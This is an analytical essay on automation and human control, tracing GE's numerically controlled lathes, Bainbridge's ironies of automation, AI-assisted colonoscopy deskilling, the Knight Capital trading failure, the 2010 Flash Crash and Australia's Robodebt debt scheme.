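Numerical control had a richer sponsor, the Air Force, which paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it from 1949. Noble, in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, puts military spending on development at $62 million. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the project for the Air Force, preferred record-playback. The MIT machine needed 15,000 commands a minute, and Edwards thought digital control suited jobs that needed 100 or fewer. A recording required no calculations or expensive computer. But the Air Force had already committed to MIT's digital computers for air defence, and Edwards eventually left in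 frustration.

By the end of 1955, the Air Force had switched $100 million of machine orders to numerical control. It also bought more than 100 of the machines for aircraft manufacturers to try. Because the government paid, the manufacturers did not need confidence in the idea to try it. An engineer at one toolmaker recalled that none of them had the slightest confidence in it at the time.

In July 1956, the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop said that with numerical control, a tape made at a planning desk in one city could start production anywhere in the world. But the inventor Lloyd Sponaugle had claimed much the same advantage for a form of record-playback in a 1944 patent application. The two technologies differed mainly in who made the tape. Earl Troup, a GE engineer, told Noble that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". His colleague Orrin Livingston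 said managers liked numerical control because there was "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue".

### Did managers choose it for control?

One objection to Noble is that record-playback could reproduce only what a machinist could already do by hand or by tracing a template, while the Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that required a tool to move along five axes at once. Recording also added its own errors to those of playback. Noble accepts much of this but replies that more than 90% of metalworking was within a machinist's abilities. He also shows that in 1951 a bid using record-playback won the contract for a five-axis machine to cut aircraft skins, although the builder later replaced the recordings with computer-made tapes. The technical limits of record-playback therefore explain why the Air Force wanted numerical control for its hardest parts, but not why numerical control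 became standard for simple ones.

The evidence about motive is thinner. Noble relies heavily on what engineers at one company remembered some thirty years later, and the Air Force had destroyed records he needed. The same engineers also gave him ordinary commercial reasons why record-playback failed. The system was unfinished, its 200 or so electronic tubes alarmed factory managers, and GE would not market it directly to the small firms that might have wanted it. Noble was also hardly neutral, since he intended the book to contribute to the labour movement.

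The evidence that the choice affected who had control is better than the evidence about its motive. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machines in British factories. He found that machinists kept control of the work and their old rates of pay only where they did the programming themselves, as they did on six machines with record-playback. Six machines is a small sample, and Christenson expected managers to eventually move the programming into the office.

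Noble's critics also doubt that GE was typical. In an exchange with James Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that large aerospace firms had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. Most were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, where he thought numerical control did the opposite of deskilling. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

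Kuttner's point counts against Noble's gloomier conclusions but supports his claim that people had a choice. If machinists using the same kind of machine could become programmers at one firm and attendants at another, the technology did not determine the division of labour. This is awkward for Feenberg because it suggests that the managers' advantage came less from the design than from how each firm organised the work. By the 1980s, small computers had also made programming much easier than it was when the Air Force bought its first machines. On Noble's evidence, the Air Force's money probably did more than the managers' wish for control to make numerical control the standard, and the managers then used it to take control where they could.

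### What happened on the shop floor

GE installed numerically controlled lathes at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, believing that almost anyone could run them. It paid operators of the new lathes two grades less than operators of conventional lathes, although both groups often made the same parts.

Programmers could not foresee everything that would happen at the machine. Tools wore down and rough castings varied, so a tape that had worked in the morning might spoil a part in the afternoon. Noble puts the chance of error in a new program at over 90%. At first, most programmers had little or no experience of cutting metal. Machinists therefore had to check dimensions during the cut, adjust the tools, and stop the machine when something looked wrong. They also used the override controls to change the programmed speeds.

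Managers believed machinists used the overrides to slow production, and sometimes they did. One engineer drew up a plan to lock the controls, but GE never carried it out because machinists could not make good parts without them. Instead, the company measured the share of time each machine ran under tape control and set a target of 80%. A machinist who paused the program to save an expensive part therefore lowered the machine's measured performance.

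The low pay grade made things worse, because people took the jobs to get into the factory and then transferred to better-paid ones before they had learned to run the lathes well. The workers struck for a week in October 1964 and for 28 days in early 1965, and won the higher grade. But supervisors kept pressuring them, and many machinists stopped doing anything beyond their instructions. "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers," some of them said. They no longer cleaned lint out of the tape readers or prevented collisions that they could see coming. The part of the factory with the most advanced equipment had the highest scrap rate and the lowest productivity.

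### The Pilot Program

In 1968 GE tried giving machinists back some of the control. Its Pilot Program began with seven lathes and 21 machinists, who worked without a foreman and received a 10% bonus. They helped correct programs, diagnose faults and improve cutting paths. In June 1970, GE let them schedule the work as well, and according to Noble, output rose and losses fell immediately.

GE had already tried to manage without its machinists during a 101-day strike in 1969, when supervisors ran the machines. When the machinists came back, they found about a quarter of a million dollars' worth of rework to do.

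It is uncertain whether the Pilot Program paid for itself. Its manager, Austin De Groat, calculated a net saving of $190,000 in 1970, but in 1974 another manager put its cost at $800,000 a year. GE had not recorded a reliable baseline, and the mix of engine parts kept changing. In 1972, the company said it could find no improvement in machine use, but it was still counting tape time. That same year, a visiting General Motors executive reported less scrap and fewer defects but noted that GE could not prove the savings without a baseline.

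A manager at GE's headquarters raised other worries in a May 1971 memorandum. He asked about the long-range implications of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant", and whether the company was paying too much. The memorandum is better evidence of motive than the engineers' recollections because it was written at the time, though it concerns the Pilot Program and not the original choice of machine.

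The union wanted to extend the programme to more of the factory, but GE refused, brought back the foremen in 1974 and ended the programme in 1975. During the final months, a manager annoyed by the mess on the floor told everyone to shut down the machines and sweep. He forgot to tell them to stop, so they swept all day. Afterwards, scrap and stoppages increased again, and the lathes once more held up production.

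Noble concludes that GE knowingly gave up profitable production to keep its power over the workforce. The missing baseline makes that hard to establish. GE may have believed that the programme cost more than it saved, and its managers had little chance of learning otherwise because they had kept a measure that counted the machinists' most useful interventions as lost time.

### The hardest tasks and the least practice

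Noble's machinists had to deal with whatever the programmer had failed to foresee. In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a general explanation of this kind of work in a short paper called "Ironies of Automation". She was writing about the people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft (she calls them "operators", but they are the people at the controls, who usually work for the organisation that deploys the system). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

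1. Designers automate the tasks that they know how to specify.
2. People keep the tasks that the designers could not specify, which are often the hardest.
3. People do these tasks only when the automation fails, so they get little practice.
4. Between failures they have to watch a system that nearly always works, and their attention drifts.
5. When it does fail, they must take over quickly, at a moment when something unusual has gone wrong.

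Training has limits, because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge also finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes her as saying that the most successful systems may need "the greatest investment in human operator training".

The lathes at Lynn fit the first two steps better than the other three. They failed so often that the machinists got plenty of practice. GE lost skill mainly because experienced people left badly paid jobs and those who stayed stopped volunteering what they knew. If the programs had been more reliable, the machinists would have intervened less and their skill might have faded as Bainbridge describes.

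An example with invented figures shows why firms accept this risk. Suppose a lathe goes wrong ten times a shift and the machinist catches 95% of the faults, missing one every two shifts. Engineers then remove 99.9% of the faults. The lathe now goes wrong once in 100 shifts, perhaps twice a year, and the machinist is so out of practice that they catch only half of the faults. They still miss only one every 200 shifts, a hundredth as many as before. The new arrangement is worse only if the remaining faults do more than a hundred times as much damage, which is plausible for an aircraft but less so for a lathe.

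Automation has tended to make flying safer overall, but it may also have contributed to some accidents. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review in The New Atlantis of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, describes two crashes in 2009 in which the autopilot disconnected and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. One killed 50 people near Buffalo, New York, and the other killed all 228 on a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Carr attributes such accidents partly to years of watching instruments instead of flying. However, two crashes cannot show how often pilots would have made the same mistake without automation.

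### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctors used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared the doctors' performance in examinations without AI during the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

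When doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the software arrived. Perhaps the doctors had come to rely on the software so much that it no longer made up for what they missed, or perhaps a change in patients or workload lowered both rates. Three months also seems a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have searched less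 carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out, a habit that might be easier to reverse. The study is a reason for hospitals to monitor how well doctors work without AI, but it is not strong evidence of permanent skill loss.

Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that write software. An agent typically drafts a plan, and a person approves it before the agent starts. The plans are long, confidently worded and usually right, so a reviewer can easily miss the one serious error in a hundred lines. Office workers seldom have to react in seconds, as pilots do, but a company that wants its agents to work faster than people will also want reviewers to approve plans faster than they can properly read them. Friedrichsen argues from experience and does not measure how many errors reviewers miss.

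### Who gained power and who lost control at Lynn

GE was the operator at Lynn, and its managers gained power over the machinists. The managers decided who wrote the programs, abolished piecework (payment by the part), and phased out the bonus while having machinists keep many of the extra duties they had taken on in the Pilot Program. How much power managers gained also depended on the union. A union researcher who asked other unions in the 1960s about pay on the new machines found that it had sometimes fallen and sometimes stayed the same. He thought the difference depended on the local union's strength and how well it negotiated.

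The managers lost control of quality and output. They had delegated the cutting to a tape, which could repeat only what the programmer had foreseen, and they had alienated the machinists who could deal with unforeseen problems. Wiener's argument from speed does not explain this loss, because the machinists at Lynn often understood the problem in time, and some of them chose not to act. Hegel's story of the master who depends on his servant fits GE better, although the machinists, unlike the servant, could go on strike.

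The managers could have intervened throughout. They could stop any lathe, and for several years they were testing a promising remedy, but it required them to share authority with the machinists. This mostly supports the critical theorist, except that GE itself bore much of the cost of scrap and delays. GE sold engines to the military, however, and may have been able to pass some of that cost on.

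GE could reject the remedy because it still had skilled machinists on the shop floor to correct the tapes. A hospital that trains all its new doctors with AI may not have that option in twenty years, because by then it might employ nobody who has worked without AI.

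## Knight Capital: trading faster than its owners could intervene

A machinist at Lynn could see a cut going wrong and stop the lathe, but nobody could watch over trades that way at Knight Capital Group, a New Jersey stockbroking firm that carried out orders for other brokers and traded on its own account. Knight's chief executive told Congress that the firm made about 4 million trades a day and responded to orders in milliseconds (Joyce, 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*). That is about 170 trades a second during the trading day, from a firm with some 1,500 employees. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares.

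The speed also benefited small investors. Joyce said that the industry took nearly 12 seconds to carry out a small investor's order in 2004 and less than one by 2012, and that trading had become cheaper. He told Congress that high-speed computers "are not the problem" six weeks before one of Knight's own systems nearly bankrupted the firm.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, reconstructed the failure in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The system at fault was an order router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges.

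Until 2003, Knight used a router function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

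In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that determines which code the router runs. "Yes" had once switched on Power Peg, which they meant to delete so that "yes" would run the new code instead. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

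From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

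Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an internal account, and the head of the New York Stock Exchange said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, as Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. But the internal account pooled trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight's main monitoring tool also fell behind when volume was high, and its figures became inaccurate.

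Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, a natural response to a fault that appears on the day of a change. This made those servers run Power Peg as well, because they still held its code and customers' orders were now arriving with the flag set to "yes". Removing the new code would have been safe if nothing else had changed.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly as many as Knight normally made in a day. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning. Shares in Wizzard Software, a small company, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

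Knight lost more than $460 million. Its shares fell 75% in two days, as Rexrode (2012) reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*. A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for a majority stake, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO. The SEC (2013) collected $12 million from Knight in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to limit the risks of their market access.

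### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight's 45 minutes of trading led to a loss of $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The average is rough because trading peaked at 9:58 and the final loss depended on what Knight got for the shares afterwards.

The SEC's order does not say how long Knight's staff took to find the fault. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources, as saying that the exchange called Knight at about 9:35 and that traders and supervisors struggled to locate the problem. The faulty trading went on until about 10:15. At the average rate, Knight lost about $410 million in those 40 minutes. Finding the fault within five minutes of the call would have limited that loss to about $50 million. The same sources said the exchange called several times and then decided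 to shut Knight off, whereas the SEC's order says only that Knight stopped sending the orders. If the exchange did end the trading, Knight's staff may not have found the fault before it stopped.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault and looked for the cause afterwards, so this is not a perfect example of Wiener's machine that acts faster than people can understand it. Other traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight usually had a switch that halted trading at once, and that even a minute or two of delay would have surprised them. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading.

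An automatic limit would have stopped the trading even sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The final position was about $6.65 billion. If it grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million in less than a second. Even at a tenth of that pace, it would have taken only about eight seconds. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of the position. At that rate, it would have lost around $140,000 if trading had stopped at the limit.

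Knight knew how to build such a control, because it already had one that shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

In Knight's defence, cutting off a large broker is a drastic step when nobody yet knows how much money is at stake. Joyce later objected to proposals for market-wide kill switches because they might stop all of a firm's trading when only one part was faulty. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* found this position odd, given that Knight had lacked an effective switch of its own. His objection has some force against a switch that shuts off the whole firm,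 but it doesn't apply to a limit on one router.

So speed explains why a 45-minute delay was ruinous, but it explains much less about why the delay happened. Knight also lacked an automated check that could have met the "unless" condition in step 4. Although no person could have approved 170 trades a second, a few lines of code could have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.

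### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, two years before Knight's failure, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion. No single firm's system had malfunctioned. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

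An investment firm wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of this size, the firm had entered some of the orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion. This time, selling 75,000 took about 20 minutes.

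High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. The term has no precise legal definition, but it refers to firms that place orders within tiny fractions of a second (Congressional Research Service, *High-Frequency Trading*, 2014). These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon sold the contracts, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program counted all these trades as volume and sold faster.

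A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands $n$ times within the minute. The program then settles at a rate of

$$\frac{0.09 \times 10{,}000}{1 - 0.09n}$$

contracts a minute. This is about 990 if each contract changes hands once, 1,640 if it changes hands five times, and 9,000 at ten times. Above about 11 times there is no rate at which the program settles, so it sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell.

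At 2:45 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused the market for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price of E-minis began to recover, but by then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible way for a firm to control its own system, but together the pauses made the market worse, leaving some shares with almost no buyers and trading for a penny. Winner used the term apraxia for the disorder of a large system when some of its links stop working. This case is similar, except that the owners had set the links to stop.

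### The dispute about the cause

The official report did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said it was one of perhaps 250 that had traded E-minis at the time and had not meant to disrupt the market. Regulators had already accepted that the seller was only hedging, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* describes a conference where most of the market professionals doubted that a single order could have done so much.

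A seller who only sells can push the price down much further than its share of trading would suggest. Duffy (2010), in testimony for the CME, reported that investors traded about 1.6 million E-minis in the hour around the crash, so the 75,000 contracts sold were less than 5% of the total. These figures seem to support the doubters, but much of that volume was fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

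*The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded in the same way as on the previous three days. But that does not show that their usual behaviour was harmless during an unusually large sale.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to move the price. They said that he had also contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, although many people doubted that one man could have mattered so much. It may be a mistake to look for one culprit, because it took the selling program, the fast traders and the firms that withdrew together to produce a crash on this scale. A manipulator could have added to the pressure without being the main cause.

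### Pausing the market

American exchanges could already halt the whole market after a very large fall, but the fall on 6 May did not trigger a halt. Two weeks later, the SEC said it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. Under the first version, a stock stopped trading for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In 2012, the SEC approved a replacement called limit-up/limit-down, which blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

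A pause gives people time to decide whether a price makes sense, which they cannot do for every trade. How much time they need depends on the cause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Overlapping pauses can also make securities harder to price. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading well over a thousand times, and traders struggled to price funds that held shares that were not trading.

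The pauses for individual stocks were in force when Knight's router failed, but they did not save Knight. Price changes trigger these pauses, and a firm can lose a great deal of money on a huge number of slightly bad trades in a stock whose price hardly moves. Only Knight could have set a limit on how much of its own money to risk.

### One firm's system and everyone's market

Knight lost control of servers and code that it owned entirely, and better management would probably have prevented the failure. On 6 May, most firms kept control of their own systems, but nobody controlled what those systems did together. The remedy therefore had to come from exchanges and regulators, who could act on the whole market. The seller might also have prevented the crash by putting a price limit in its program, but a regulator could not rely on every large seller to do so.

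Knight's trading systems had given it power over a large share of the market but little power over people, because its customers could go elsewhere. At least two institutions had stopped trading with it by the next day. For 45 minutes, Knight's orders moved prices far more than usual. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up more than half of the trading. But nobody at Knight had chosen those movements, so they were not power it could use. Knight had lost control of its orders and its capital, though it could have intervened from 8:01 that morning if anyone had read the emails.

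Knight's shareholders bore most of the harm, which a critical theorist would not expect, while other traders got better or worse prices by luck. Wiener's account fits the 45 minutes when staff tried to intervene and failed, but the instrumentalist account is a better fit for the previous year, when Knight could have installed ordinary safeguards and carelessly did not.

The investment firm could sell in minutes what had once taken hours, but on 6 May the market briefly lost the ability to set sensible prices. Nobody gained lasting power from the crash itself. No trading firm could have restored sensible prices alone, but the CME was able to intervene and did.

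Neither case involved a program with aims of its own. Power Peg kept trading because it had lost its counter, and unplugging the server would have stopped it. Exchanges could also undo some of the damage. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices shortly before, and in 2012 the New York Stock Exchange cancelled some of the trades in six stocks. They could do this because buyers and sellers did not exchange the money and shares until three business days after a trade.

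## Robodebt: automated debt notices and the officials who could have stopped them

The Australian scheme that the press named Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and billed people on benefits for debts they often did not owe. It used annual tax records to estimate what people had earned each fortnight. Officials had more than four years to stop it, compared with the 45 minutes Knight's staff had to stop the system that was ruining their firm. Government lawyers had questioned this estimation method before the scheme began, so slow human reactions cannot explain why it lasted.

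The former judge Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, into the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of what went wrong.

### What the computer took over

The Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. For years, Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. Where the two figures differed, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipients, and asked employers for details if the difference remained unexplained.

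In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this one. Officers could not have worked through so many files by hand, so the new process largely did without them:

1. A computer compared the employer's figure with what the person had declared.
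2. If the figures differed, the department sent the person a letter telling them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the computer spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
4. If the resulting fortnightly income was too high for the benefit paid, the department demanded the difference, and could add a 10% penalty.

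From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. It deducted debts from people's current benefits, took their tax refunds or sent in debt collectors.

The process also reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously needed evidence that someone owed money, but now the recipient had to show that they did not, sometimes for wages earned five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debt notices did not explain how the computer had calculated the amount.

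The recipient's reply was the department's replacement for the officers' decisions, in the terms of step 4 of the argument. But in the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no income. They report their income correctly. Their employer tells the tax office that they earned A$26,000 that year, and the computer divides this by 26. They then appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing.

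In a simplified example with invented rates, the benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, and recipients can earn A$100 before it falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. With no income, the person was entitled to the full A$600 and owes nothing. But the computer uses an income of A$1,000, which would have entitled them to only A$150. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and a 10% penalty brings the demand to A$6,435.

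More generally, if someone earns $Y$ dollars in a year, all of it while off benefits, and then spends $b$ fortnights on benefits with no income, the false debt before any penalty is

$$D = b\,t\left(\frac{Y}{26} - f\right),$$

where $f$ is the amount a recipient can earn before the benefit falls and $t$ is the reduction for each further dollar. (The formula applies as long as the averaged income is above $f$ but not high enough to reduce the benefit to zero.) The true debt is zero however much the person earned while working.

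Averaging can also understate a real debt. Suppose a second person is on the same benefit all year, earns A$2,000 in each of two fortnights and reports none of it. They are entitled to nothing in those two fortnights, so they owe A$1,200. Averaging spreads the A$4,000 across the whole year, so the computer calculates a debt of only about A$700.

The method works for people whose pay never varies. It also works for a job with steady pay if the employer gives the exact dates, because the computer then assigns the income to the right fortnights. But employers only had to specify the financial year, and people with steady full-time work all year are not the most likely to claim unemployment benefit.

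Some clerks made the same mistake by hand in 2015, when the department first tried a manual version that also relied on the tax figures. Automation let the department repeat the mistake for many thousands of people, without an officer who might have phoned the employer and found that the job had ended in December.

### The warnings

According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, Human Services had decided to develop the proposal alone, but Social Services asked its own lawyers about it. In November 2014, the lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that Social Services thought the plan would need new legislation. One of those ministers, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan further.

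By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. Holmes points out that a law permitting averaging would have had to change people's entitlements years after the event. Parliament and the public would have objected, so officials who wanted the savings had a reason not to raise the question of legislation.

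The scheme became a national scandal in December 2016 and January 2017, when newspapers ran many stories about people who first heard of their debts from debt collectors. Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and was examining the scheme. It handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

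More warnings followed:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. | Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging other people's income. |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. | Officials left the advice in draft and did not act on it. |
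| March 2019 | Government solicitors gave similar advice about a woman who had challenged her debt in the Federal Court. | Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and sought another opinion. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, agreed that averaging alone could not establish a debt. | On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on this basis. |

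### Refunds, settlements and proceedings up to 2026

In 2020 the government promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt that relied on averaging. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people, just under A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. That November it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, on top of the refunds. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the plaintiffs appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and that the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or up to A$548 million with costs. The Royal Commission attributed at least three suicides to the scheme.

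A court approved the second settlement in June 2026, by which time the affair had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*). About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August 2026, the company that had funded the class action appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

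Holmes referred a number of people for investigation in a sealed chapter of her report, which the government has since released. The Australian Public Service Commission finished its inquiries in September 2024 with several fines and demotions but no dismissals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. It reconsidered after an independent inspector found that its commissioner should have stayed out of the decision because of his close association with one of the six.

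The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the two departments prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. All the investigations Holmes recommended were over by the spring of 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

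### Did "the system" serve as cover?

The Robodebt algorithm divided annual income by the number of fortnights, as officials had specified. TRT World nevertheless blames the false debts on "a faulty automated algorithm". On one reading, calling the system faulty hides a series of human choices. Hipólito and Podosky would recognise this pattern, and Marcuse would have called it a technological veil.

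Much of what Holmes found in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) supports this reading. She describes "dishonesty and collusion" to stop people discovering that the scheme had no legal basis. Officials could have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, but the government chose to "double down" and attack its critics in the media. It hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of the consultants' critical report. Holmes's recommendations also support this reading. Two of the 57 come under automated decision-making, and 13 deal with government lawyers and their advice. Two of those 13 would require officials who leave legal advice in draft to record their reasons within three months.

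However, the computer was not the main cover. When Holmes writes that Social Services "obtained cover" in 2017, she means the lawyer's opinion. Ministers insisted that the system had not changed, instead of blaming a machine for acting on its own. Their claim was false but sounded plausible because the government had matched tax and benefit records for years. The technology helped them by making a new way of proving debts look like a faster version of an old routine.

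### Or did nobody have real control?

On the rival reading, responsibility was so divided that nobody could both see the whole scheme and stop it. Human Services ran the computer, and Social Services had the legal advice but did not pass it on, according to SBS News. Cabinet approved a proposal that left out the scheme's central feature. The Ombudsman depended on the departments for information. Tribunal members could cancel one person's debt but not the method behind it, and other recipients could not learn from these decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. A summary of the findings in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists checks that might have stopped the scheme "but did not or could not". On this reading, the scheme resembles autonomous technology in Ellul and Winner's sense.

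Holmes recommended that the two departments consult each other on legal advice and disclose it wherever their work overlaps, and that the government review how it had divided the work between them.

Morrison's case shows how hard it is to hold someone responsible in such an arrangement. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to him, quotes the sealed chapter's finding that he failed in his ministerial responsibility to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful. The anti-corruption commission did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. Morrison welcomed that finding, and AAP News quotes him as saying ministers "must be able to rely on the accuracy of the advice" from their departments. The two bodies were partly answering different questions, since a minister can fail to check a proposal without being dishonest. In Aghion and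 Tirole's terms, Morrison had formal authority over the proposal, but the officials who drafted it had much of the real authority. Still, he had signed a document in February saying that the plan would need legislation, and he could have asked in March why it no longer did.

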